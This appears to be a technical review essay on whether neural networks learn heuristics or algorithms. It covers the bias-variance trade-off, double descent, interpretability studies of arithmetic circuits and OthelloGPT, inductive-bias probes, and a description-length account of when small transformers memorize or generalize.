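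A Bayesian model can also use rules that ignore information, such as take-the-best, which stops at the first cue that discriminates between the options. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019) inferred from data how probable each combination of cue order and cue directions was (four cues allow 384 combinations). Their model predicted about as well as ordinary take-the-best or better, and it beat logistic regression on three of four data sets. On the fourth, about mileage, logistic regression did better except with the smallest training set. Each rule in the model still stops at the first discriminating cue, but an average over many rules can depend on several cues.

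### Whether a learner can find the right prior

A learner can use a better prior only if it can find one. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, objects that we can't explain a heuristic's success by its fit to the environment without knowing the environment's probabilities, which are unknown for many real problems. He also argues that a model can predict well because its assumptions differ from reality.

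One of his examples is an offender who committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County. The centroid method predicts that an offender lives at the average location of the crimes. A more complex model assumes that offenders are less likely to strike farther from home, and calculates the probability that the offender lives at each location. With all 15 crimes, the complex model found the burglar's home almost exactly, while the centroid method missed by about 1.5 kilometers. With fewer than nine crimes, the centroid method had the lower average error because its predictions varied less from sample to sample.

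The centroid method's assumption was false for this burglar, so the method did not succeed by describing the environment accurately. The example also does not show that ignoring information is the best policy, because Brighton's comparison did not include a compromise that starts from the centroid and moves toward the complex model as crimes accumulate. Such a compromise might have beaten both methods.

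Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that choosing a heuristic is much like choosing a prior, and that no efficient method finds the best heuristic in general. With enough data, a learner can test several heuristics on part of the sample. But this test is unreliable when data are scarce, which is when heuristics have their largest advantage.

Parpart and colleagues deliberately set aside how much computation the models need. They leave open the possibility that intermediate models need too much for the brain, which would then use heuristics as simpler approximations. In that case, ignoring information would save effort but lose some accuracy.

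### Stopping early when precision is uncertain

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) derives a reason to stop reading cues early that applies even when computation carries no penalty. The learner is unsure how precise, or free of noise, its cues are. It minimizes expected free energy, a quantity from active inference, which is a theory of how agents perceive and act. In Bogdan's version, each new cue lowers expected free energy by providing information about the answer, but raises it by changing the learner's beliefs about precision.

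The learner should stop consulting cues once the next one would add more error than it removes. In simulations with 30 cues, the best number to use fell from 30 to five as the variance of the learner's prior over precision rose from 0.05 to 2.

The result depends on penalizing changes in belief about precision. Without that penalty, it conflicts with Good's principle, which Wheeler sets out in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Under this principle, people who maximize expected utility never expect to lose by looking at free information before they decide, if they update by Bayes' rule and their preferences stay the same. Bogdan writes that replacing expected free energy with expected utility "would dissolve" his result. The derivation therefore explains why a learner with this objective stops early, but not why stopping early would make its decisions more accurate.

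Wheeler also describes exceptions to Good's principle. In one game, a player earns 2 if neither player knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she learns it and her opponent knows that she has. Another exception applies to people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Bogdan's learner fits neither case, because it faces no opponent and has an exact probability distribution over precision.

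Bogdan also proves that his learner makes the same choices as take-the-best under a condition much like noncompensatory weights. A cue with validity v has a strength of ln(v/(1 − v)), and each cue must be stronger than all the cues after it combined. Validities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 meet the condition, with strengths of about 2.9, 1.4 and 0.6. But under that condition, a learner who read every cue would make the same choices. In Bogdan's simplest model, stopping after one cue was the strict optimum in only 40 of 1,875 parameter settings.

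He then tested seven language models on questions such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points, but did not lower it on control questions with definite answers. The effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The experiment is evidence that more reasoning can reduce accuracy, but it does not show that a penalty for changing beliefs is the reason.

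### Few parameters in a decision rule, many in a bag of heuristics

The word "heuristic" means very different things in decision science and in research on neural networks. With four cues, tallying requires learning only the direction of each cue, and take-the-best has only 384 possible settings. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models consists of many neurons, and training has to fit the range and effect of each one.

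This difference could reverse the argument from variance. A rule that covers only results between 150 and 180 gets most of its evidence from examples in that range. Where those examples are scarce, a different training sample could produce a quite different rule. A general algorithm for comparing numbers applies the same steps to every digit, so in principle every example helps to fit it. With limited data, the general algorithm could therefore have lower variance, if the network can represent it and training can find it.

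Digit counting more closely resembles the heuristics of decision science, because it is a single rule with little to fit to data. In Parpart and colleagues' terms, it is an infinitely strong prior that only the number of digits matters.

### Double descent

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how well it will generalize. Brighton warns that multilayer networks risk high variance because they have so many parameters, yet large networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well. As a model gains parameters, its test error may first fall and then rise, as it did for the polynomials fitted to London's temperatures. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can first fit the training data exactly, and can then fall again. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) credits Belkin and colleagues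 (2019) with naming this pattern double descent, although others had noticed it earlier.

Linear regression without a penalty is one of the simplest models that show this. The table gives large-sample results for independent cues of equal scale, with variance in multiples of the noise variance and squared bias as a share of the variation that the true weights produce.

| Weights per training case | Variance | Squared bias |
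|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10.0 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 90% |

Near the threshold, the model has barely enough weights to fit every case, noise included, and may need very large weights to do it. Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the calculation assumes that the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. As its penalty shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches the same solution. The variance falls because of this preference for small weights as well as the extra parameters, so the improvement again depends partly on an assumption about the answer. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) shows that models with explicit priors can follow the same curve.

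The bias grows at the same time, because the data leave more of the weights undetermined. With enough weights, this model predicts no better than one that ignores the cues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats double descent as consistent with the bias-variance decomposition and warns against concluding that larger models always generalize better.

Deep networks are harder to analyze because they also learn which features of the data to use. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), experiments clearly show double descent in deep networks, but a complete theory exists only for simpler models. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Nakkiran and colleagues showing that the second descent can also appear as training proceeds.

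Studies that train language models of increasing size generally do not find the pattern. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* suggests that regularization, such as stopping training early, may remove the peak. It also points out that parameter count may be a bad measure of these models' complexity. A large network can therefore behave like a simpler model than its size suggests, and the rule from regression that complex models overfit does not apply unchanged.

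## How to tell a bag of heuristics from an algorithm inside a trained network

To find out whether a trained network has learned a bag of heuristics or an algorithm, researchers measure its accuracy on altered inputs, read the computation inside it, switch parts of it off, or train it on a new task to see what it learns easily. They need these tests because neither the training loss nor the number of parameters shows which kind of solution the network has learned.

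### Accuracy on altered inputs

One test uses only the network's answers, on inputs where a suspected heuristic would fail. Suppose a network is trained to pick the larger of two numbers. If it only counts digits, it can't tell which number is larger when both have the same length. But a network that stays accurate on such pairs may still lack a general algorithm. It might count digits and then compare only the first ones, which would show up as errors on pairs that share both their length and their first digit.

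An altered test set can rule out particular shortcuts, but high accuracy on it does not rule out a larger collection of rules. Test results also cannot distinguish between methods that give the same answer for every input. For example, a network could compute 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 to x and then doubling the sum.

Low accuracy is ambiguous too. A model that solves an equation but fails on a word problem with the same numbers may have a separate, weaker method for word problems, or it may use one method for both and make a mistake earlier, while processing the text. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to tell which.

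### Reading the circuit for 226 − 68

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out a particular computation. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, an open language model, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They analyzed only prompts that the model answered correctly.

The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the network mattered to the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored each part's output, called its activation. They then ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one part's activation with the stored one. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the first prompt's answer, 38, more likely, that part mattered.

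The results suggest that the model computes 226 − 68 in three stages:

1. Neurons in the first feed-forward layer pick out features of each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68.
2. A few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the position of the equals sign.
3. From layer 16 onward, feed-forward neurons at that position respond to patterns in the two numbers and raise the scores of possible answers.

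The third stage produces the answer. Each neuron there has an activation h, which depends on the prompt, and a fixed output vector v, which raises the scores of certain tokens. A feed-forward layer outputs the sum of h × v over its neurons. Nikankin and colleagues therefore compared the prompts that activated a neuron with the answers whose scores its output vector raised.

The researchers sorted the neurons into types, including those that respond to number ranges, remainders or digit patterns. The table applies some of these conditions to 226 − 68 = 158.

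| Type | Condition | Does 226 − 68 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| Remainder | The first number is even | Yes |
| Remainder | The result is divisible by 8 | No, 158 leaves a remainder of 6 |
| Digit pattern | The result has 0 hundreds and ends in 5 | No |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal | No |

Some neurons, such as the range neuron in layer 24, directly raise the scores of matching answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, and often supply information to later neurons instead of directly raising the right answer's score.

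Such rules can combine to single out one number. Suppose one neuron adds 1 point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 130 to 160, and a third to every answer ending in 8. Only 158 gets 3 points, although none of the neurons could identify it alone.

To classify a neuron, the researchers compared all the prompts that a heuristic should cover with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that favor answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the correct answer's score. If the two sets of prompts overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as an example of that heuristic. They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer and classified the top 200 in each of 16 layers. For each arithmetic operation, 91% of these 3,200 neurons matched at least one heuristic.

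That figure depends on the researchers' choices. They drew up the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, and the list includes many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so each neuron had many chances to match. A neuron could also count as a match while missing up to 40% of the prompts its heuristic should cover. Reading a circuit this way can suggest what its parts do, but researchers need to intervene on those parts to show that the model depends on them.

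### Switching neurons off

In an ablation, researchers switch off part of a network to see what depends on it, either by setting its activations to zero or by fixing them at their average. Nikankin and colleagues first tested whether the most important neurons were enough to produce correct answers. In the layers that produce the answer, they kept the top 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the rest at their average activations. The model still computed the answers correctly.

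The researchers then removed one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts the heuristic should cover, and by less on other prompts. They say it did not fall further because some neurons stay inactive on prompts they should cover, and because several kinds of heuristic support each answer.

In another test, the researchers removed neurons chosen separately for each prompt. For 226 − 68, they removed neurons whose heuristics covered those numbers or their result. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply, so the classification predicted which neurons each answer depended on.

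On average, prompts the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But on the correct prompts, the neurons together raised the right answer's score slightly more.

Ablation is good evidence that the heuristic neurons cause the answers, but it can't by itself rule out an algorithm. A network could add numbers column by column, using a separate neuron for each pair of digits. Removing the neuron for 7 + 1 would then affect only sums with those digits in the same column, even though the network was carrying out a general algorithm. Further evidence is needed to show how the specialized parts fit together.

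### How the heuristics develop, and the limits of the study

A network might first learn heuristics and later replace them with an algorithm, or the reverse. To look for such a change, Nikankin and colleagues studied published training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B. The earliest one they analyzed was from step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first did well enough at arithmetic to study. Its answers already depended mainly on heuristics. At every checkpoint they tested, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

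The heuristics changed gradually after that. Neurons that kept the same role until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each earlier stage. The researchers found no sign of a different mechanism that later disappeared.

However, even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, while Llama3-8B got 97% and 96%. The training history therefore covers the few problems that a weak model could solve, and a model that masters arithmetic might develop differently.

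The study is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes out such steps can carry out a long procedure one token at a time, even if its neurons use heuristics for each step. Each number was also a single token, so the models never received 226 as three separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that results might differ for models that read one digit at a time.

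### Later studies of arithmetic circuits

A model can work digit by digit even in the single-token format. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity depended on one column of a three-digit sum, such as the units. They then copied these neurons' activations from one sum to another.

For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the activations of the units-digit neurons from the second sum to the first changed only the last digit of the model's answer, from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such copying changed only the intended digit in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the larger Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

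Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models use structured arithmetic processes as well as heuristics. Their main experiments left out sums with carries, where one column affects the next, but they report that Llama 3 8B uses the same mechanisms for those sums. Their circuits contain far more neurons than Nikankin and colleagues needed, partly because Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons by how well their activity separated different digit sums rather than by their effect on the answer.

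The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that favors every answer with a 6 in the tens place is a digit-pattern heuristic in one account and part of the tens circuit in the other. Baeumel and colleagues also cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of a sum and one for its last digit. For 347 + 231, knowing that the answer is close to 580 and ends in 8 is enough to get 578.

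Other researchers describe arithmetic circuits as algorithms. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work on a "Clock" algorithm, in which medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The Clock algorithm builds on a similar one that researchers had fully worked out in small transformers trained only on modular addition.

These studies used plain sums. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats and mostly belonged to the same types of heuristic. Ablations showed that the later layers depended on these shared neurons in every format.

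Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the copied activations came from layers where the answer can already be read, so the copying may have just transferred the finished answer. The overlap and the ablations are stronger evidence that the formats share a method.

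### The dispute over OthelloGPT

Othello is a board game played on 64 squares. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces change color. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on lists of random legal moves, without the board as input, to predict which moves could come next.

Researchers have nevertheless decoded the Othello board from the network's activations using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from those activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on one with random weights. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then showed that simpler, linear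 probes work if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

The network also uses this information. When researchers edited its activations until the probes indicated a different board, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. Many people took these results as evidence that OthelloGPT has a world model, an internal representation of the situation that produces its data.

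*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, examined how the network computes the state of the board. When a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This rule is often right, but it also applies when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

The post also identified neurons that detect legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's pieces with one of the player's own at the end. Neurons in just three layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average and barely affected other moves. Switching off similar neurons in the final layer instead raised the move's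 probability by 15 percentage points.

Probes show what information a network contains, and the post describes how OthelloGPT produces that information. Finding heuristics is compatible with decoding the board, because a board assembled from hundreds of local rules can still be accurate. OthelloGPT's top-ranked move is illegal only about 0.01% of the time. A bag of independent heuristics is the post's preferred explanation, but its evidence does not rule out that the network has also learned one compact algorithm.

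Yuan and Søgaard strengthened the evidence for a shared board representation. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that they could map one model's internal representations closely onto another's, in some cases without any matched examples. But models with similar representations may still use different procedures. On the largest data set, the models predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but when they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

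### What a network learns easily next

Researchers can also study a network's method without identifying its parts, by measuring how quickly it learns a new task. The network should learn faster if it can reuse what it already computes. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) applies this test to the two ways of computing 2x + 2.

Suppose a network doubles x and then adds 2. To compute 4x + 2 instead, it only has to change the multiplier from 2 to 4, but to compute 4x + 4, it has to change both numbers. The reverse is true of a network that adds 1 and then doubles the sum, because 4x + 4 equals 4(x + 1) and requires one change, while 4x + 2 equals 4(x + ½) and requires two. A network that has memorized four separate answers has to change all four in either case, so it should learn both tasks equally fast.

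In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) tried to identify which algorithm each of 100 small networks used after learning 2x + 2. They trained each network further on six pairs of new tasks, such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, in which each task favored a different algorithm. They assigned a network an algorithm if it learned the task favoring that algorithm faster in at least five of the six pairs.

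The test classified 13 of the 100 networks as doubling first and 54 as adding first, and left 33 unclassified. If each pair had been a coin toss, it would have classified only about 22 on average. Other tests could not reliably tell the two groups apart. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, even on numbers far outside the training range, and probes could read both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every layer.

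The networks clearly differ in how they learn, but the difference may not reflect the order of their steps. Any network that computes 2x + 2 can switch to 4x + 4 by doubling its output layer. It can also switch to 4x + 2 by doubling its input weights, if it is accurate on the larger inputs this produces. The test may therefore partly measure whether the input weights or the output layer change more easily in training.

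Morrison and colleagues report a similar problem with their learning test. They built a tiny network by hand whose parts clearly doubled a number and then added 2. The network learned like one that doubles first under one training method, but like one that adds first under another. They leave open whether the test was wrong in the second case or whether learning speed should define which algorithm a network uses. The test also requires a network that can still learn, and it could need too much data for the largest language models.

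### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a world model by training the network further. Their inductive bias probe measures whether the network generalizes from a few new examples according to the true state of the situation. In Othello, the state is the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

The test gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network on a small number of labeled inputs. The researchers then compare its predictions on other inputs, and repeat the process with new labels. They calculate two measures:

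- **Respecting state (R-IB)** is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction.
- **Distinguishing state (D-IB)** is 1 minus the probability that two inputs with different states get the same prediction.

Both are necessary, because a network that always predicts 1 would respect state perfectly but never distinguish one state from another.

The table shows some results for Othello and for a simpler task, in which the network follows an agent moving along a line of five positions. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The untrained transformer had random weights at the start of the test.

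| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on Othello games did not make the transformer's predictions on new tasks more consistent with the board, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. Yet about 90% or more of every trained network's top predictions were legal Othello moves.

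Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. On new tasks, the networks also gave more similar predictions for different boards if the legal moves were the same. This fits the training objective. The loss depends only on predicting the next move, so tracking differences between boards that don't affect that move can't lower it.

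### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets around simulated suns. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions it had not seen. They then tested whether it generalized according to Newton's laws, under which a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The model did this poorly, often making different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

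The researchers next trained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions.

The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. But the same search found the correct law every time for a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities.

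Symbolic regression looks for a formula whether or not a simple one exists, so the strange formulas may not be what the transformer computes. But the comparison shows that the method could have found Newton's law and that the transformer's force predictions did not follow it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. Before training, tokens for neighboring positions were no more alike than tokens for distant ones. After training, the model still had only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to compute.

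Liu and colleagues made three changes:

1. They gave the transformer coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained it to minimize squared error.
2. They added random noise to the earlier positions in its input, so that it learned to tolerate small errors in its own predictions.
3. They varied how many earlier positions it could use, from 100 down to 2.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

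**next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²**

A model that receives only a planet's last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on gravity, to predict the next position. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue the curve, in line with the astronomer Johannes Kepler's description of orbits.

Linear probes on the model's activations showed this difference. With two positions, the probes predicted the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect) but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

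The experiment shows that transformers can represent the Newtonian force without a built-in law of gravity. It does not directly overturn the earlier result, because Liu and colleagues used a simpler data set with a fixed sun and did not run the inductive bias probe. In their data, the force also depends only on the planet's position, so a probe could recover it even if the model does not use it to make predictions.

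The models with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Minimizing prediction error therefore favored Kepler's method, and the researchers got Newton's only by withholding information. Fitting an ellipse is a general algorithm for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, but not for predicting forces or orbits in systems with several large bodies.

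### When a set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm

Every algorithm consists of simple steps, so finding simple rules inside a network does not show that the network lacks an algorithm. In 2024, LessWrong users debated how to distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. One post, *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, defines a heuristic as a simple, local and understandable function that a network learns from its training data. It proposes that a bag of such heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes. On this view, networks generalize by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

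Critics objected that the hypothesis rules out almost nothing, because any computation can be broken into simple functions if the bag is large enough. Each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but that does not make the whole machine understandable. The post's author agreed that some versions of the hypothesis cannot be disproved, but argued that researchers can test whether people can understand the pieces. One critic suggested stricter versions, such as one in which each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones.

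The two sides also disagreed about how the language model GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did unusually well on shifts of 13, which are especially common in text, and this suggests it learned a rule for that case. But it also tended to do better on short shifts than on long ones, as it would if it moved letters one place at a time and sometimes made a mistake. One participant saw this as evidence that GPT-4 was carrying out a general method imperfectly. Another replied that rules for moving a letter one place, which the model can combine only a limited number of times, are still heuristics, but accepted that a set of such rules might also count as an algorithm.

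A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests a more precise criterion: a network's heuristics would form an algorithm if a short description could generate the whole list. This is analogous to computer science, where a family of circuits of different sizes counts as an algorithm if one finite procedure can generate them all. The comment notes that a fast circuit for adding numbers also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, because the steps of the algorithm happen in parallel.

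The neurons that recognize legal Othello moves come close to meeting this criterion. The 1,036 patterns all follow from one rule about lines of pieces, applied to different squares and directions. The rules that reconstruct the board, which are sometimes wrong and have to correct each other, are harder to describe this way.

Other commenters doubted that OthelloGPT could do much better. The obvious algorithm updates the board after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. A large set of parallel rules may be close to the best method that fits in those layers.

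By this criterion, it is not yet clear whether Llama3-8B does arithmetic with an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds could follow from one short rule for adding digits. That rule doesn't obviously explain a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180, unless the neuron is part of a systematic set that together estimates the size of the answer. Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons by type but did not look for a rule that would generate them.

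## How a learner trades lower loss against a more complex solution

A neural network that can fit its training data in two ways tends to learn the simpler solution first, and moves to the more complex one only if that lowers the loss enough. Researchers have expressed this trade-off in formulas that predict when a small transformer will switch between solutions. The simpler solution is sometimes the general algorithm and sometimes the shortcut, so a preference for simplicity can help or harm generalization.

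### Simplicity bias and description length

According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), neural networks show simplicity bias, the preference for simple functions, even before training.

One common measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits it takes to write a function down. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No program can calculate this length for every function, so researchers estimate it, for instance with file-compression software.

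Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a problem of sending a message. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, and the sender has to pass on the N correct answers in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model p, and then sends the extra bits that the receiver needs to get from the model's predictions to the correct answers. The expected total is

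**total bits = L(p) + N × H(p)**

L(p) is the description length of the model, and H(p) is its average loss per example in bits (one bit is about 0.693 nats). The sender transmits the L(p) bits once but needs an average of H(p) more bits for every example. A short description therefore matters most when there are few examples, even if the model predicts poorly, but as the number of examples grows, a lower loss can save more bits than a longer description adds.

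Suppose a learner has to pick the larger of two numbers, and full comparison takes 100 bits more to describe than digit counting. Digit counting loses one bit on each pair whose numbers have the same length. If 5% of the training pairs tie in this way, the loss averages 0.05 bits per pair, and full comparison has a lower total of description length and loss after 100/0.05 = 2,000 pairs. If only one pair in a million ties, this takes 100 million pairs. If no pair ties, digit counting keeps the lower total however much data the learner gets.

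### Two strategies for learning in context

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested a similar trade-off on small transformers that learn from examples in the prompt. They chose a fixed number of tasks, the task diversity D, from a much larger family, and trained each transformer only on sequences from those D tasks. They did this in three settings:

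- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The transformer sees a series of draws and predicts the next one.
- **Linear regression.** Each task is a set of weights. The transformer sees inputs with their noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input.
- **Classification.** Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The transformer sees noisy copies of labeled items and has to label one more noisy copy of an item from the list.

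In each setting, a transformer can do well in two ways. The memorizing predictor stores the training tasks and averages their predictions, weighting each by how likely that task is to have produced the sequence. The generalizing predictor predicts as if the task could be any member of the family.

Suppose there are only two colors of ball and two training urns, one with 60% red balls and the other with 20%. If the first two draws are red, their probability is 0.36 under the first urn and 0.04 under the second. The memorizing predictor therefore gives the first urn a weight of 0.9 and predicts red with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each color, making the counts three and one, and predicts red with probability 0.75.

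The memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the two training urns. On a new urn with 95% red balls, it cannot give red a probability above 0.6, while the generalizing predictor's estimate approaches 0.95 with more draws. In linear regression, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression.

### The log-odds of memorizing

Wurgaft and colleagues model a trained transformer as a mixture of the two predictors. The mixture depends on the log-odds of memorizing:

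**log-odds = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β**

- **N** is the number of training steps.
- **ΔL** is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training sequences minus the memorizing predictor's.
- **ΔK^β** is the complexity gap, ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the estimated Kolmogorov complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors.
- **β** sets how heavily the network penalizes complexity.
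- **α** sets how quickly the benefit of further training shrinks.
- **γ** scales the evidence that the network gains from training.

If the log-odds are η, the memorizing predictor gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^−η) in the mixture and the generalizing predictor gets the rest. The first term of the formula is the evidence for memorizing, which grows with training. The second is the simplicity bias, which stays fixed.

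The researchers estimated K_M and K_G by compressing the Python code for each predictor, together with any data it had to store, such as the table of training urns. They calculated ΔL from the two predictors' losses. They then fitted the three remaining parameters, α, β and γ, to the transformers' predictions.

They repeated the fit for 72 maps. Each map covers one version of a setting and combines 11 training runs, with task diversities from 4 to 4,096. They fitted the parameters on 80% of each map and tested the formula on the rest. It predicted the transformers' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression, agreement of 0.92 in classification, and rank correlation of 0.97 in balls and urns. Removing any one of the three parameters made the predictions worse.

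The fit is close for so few parameters, but Wurgaft and colleagues supplied both candidate solutions themselves. The formula describes how a transformer moves between those two solutions and cannot be used to find a third. It does not apply at the very start of training, when the transformer resembles neither solution. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), some transformers also did not reach the full memorization that the formula predicts.

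### Why generalization can appear first and fade later

The two predictors have equal weight when the log-odds are zero, which happens at training step

**N\* = (ΔK^β / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))**

For example, with γ = 1, α = 0.5, a loss gap of 0.02 and a complexity gap of 10, the crossover comes at (10/0.02)² = 250,000 steps.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | Log-odds | Weight on memorizing |
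|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 160,000 | 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 360,000 | 12 | 2 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 | more than 99.9% |

Either doubling the complexity gap to 20 or halving the loss gap moves the crossover to 1,000,000 steps. The effect is this large because, with α = 0.5, a network needs four times as much training to gain twice the evidence.

In this example, the transformer handles new tasks well for about the first 200,000 steps, then loses that ability while its training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this transient generalization. It occurs because the generalizing predictor is simpler, as it needs no table of tasks, but the memorizing predictor fits the training tasks better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also explains the effect in linear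 regression by a changing balance between loss and complexity, but measures complexity differently.

As Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, the models memorized more and the fitted value of β fell exponentially, which suggests that larger networks penalize complexity less. If the memorizing predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalizing one takes 1,000, the complexity gap is about 5.5 at β = 0.3 and about 1.6 at β = 0.2. With α again at 0.5, this smaller gap makes the crossover come more than eleven times sooner.

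### Task-diversity thresholds

Adding training tasks delays memorization in two ways. It lengthens the table the memorizing predictor has to store, which widens the complexity gap. It also narrows the loss gap, because a large enough set of stored tasks covers the whole family fairly well. In the balls-and-urns setting, the crossover time grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

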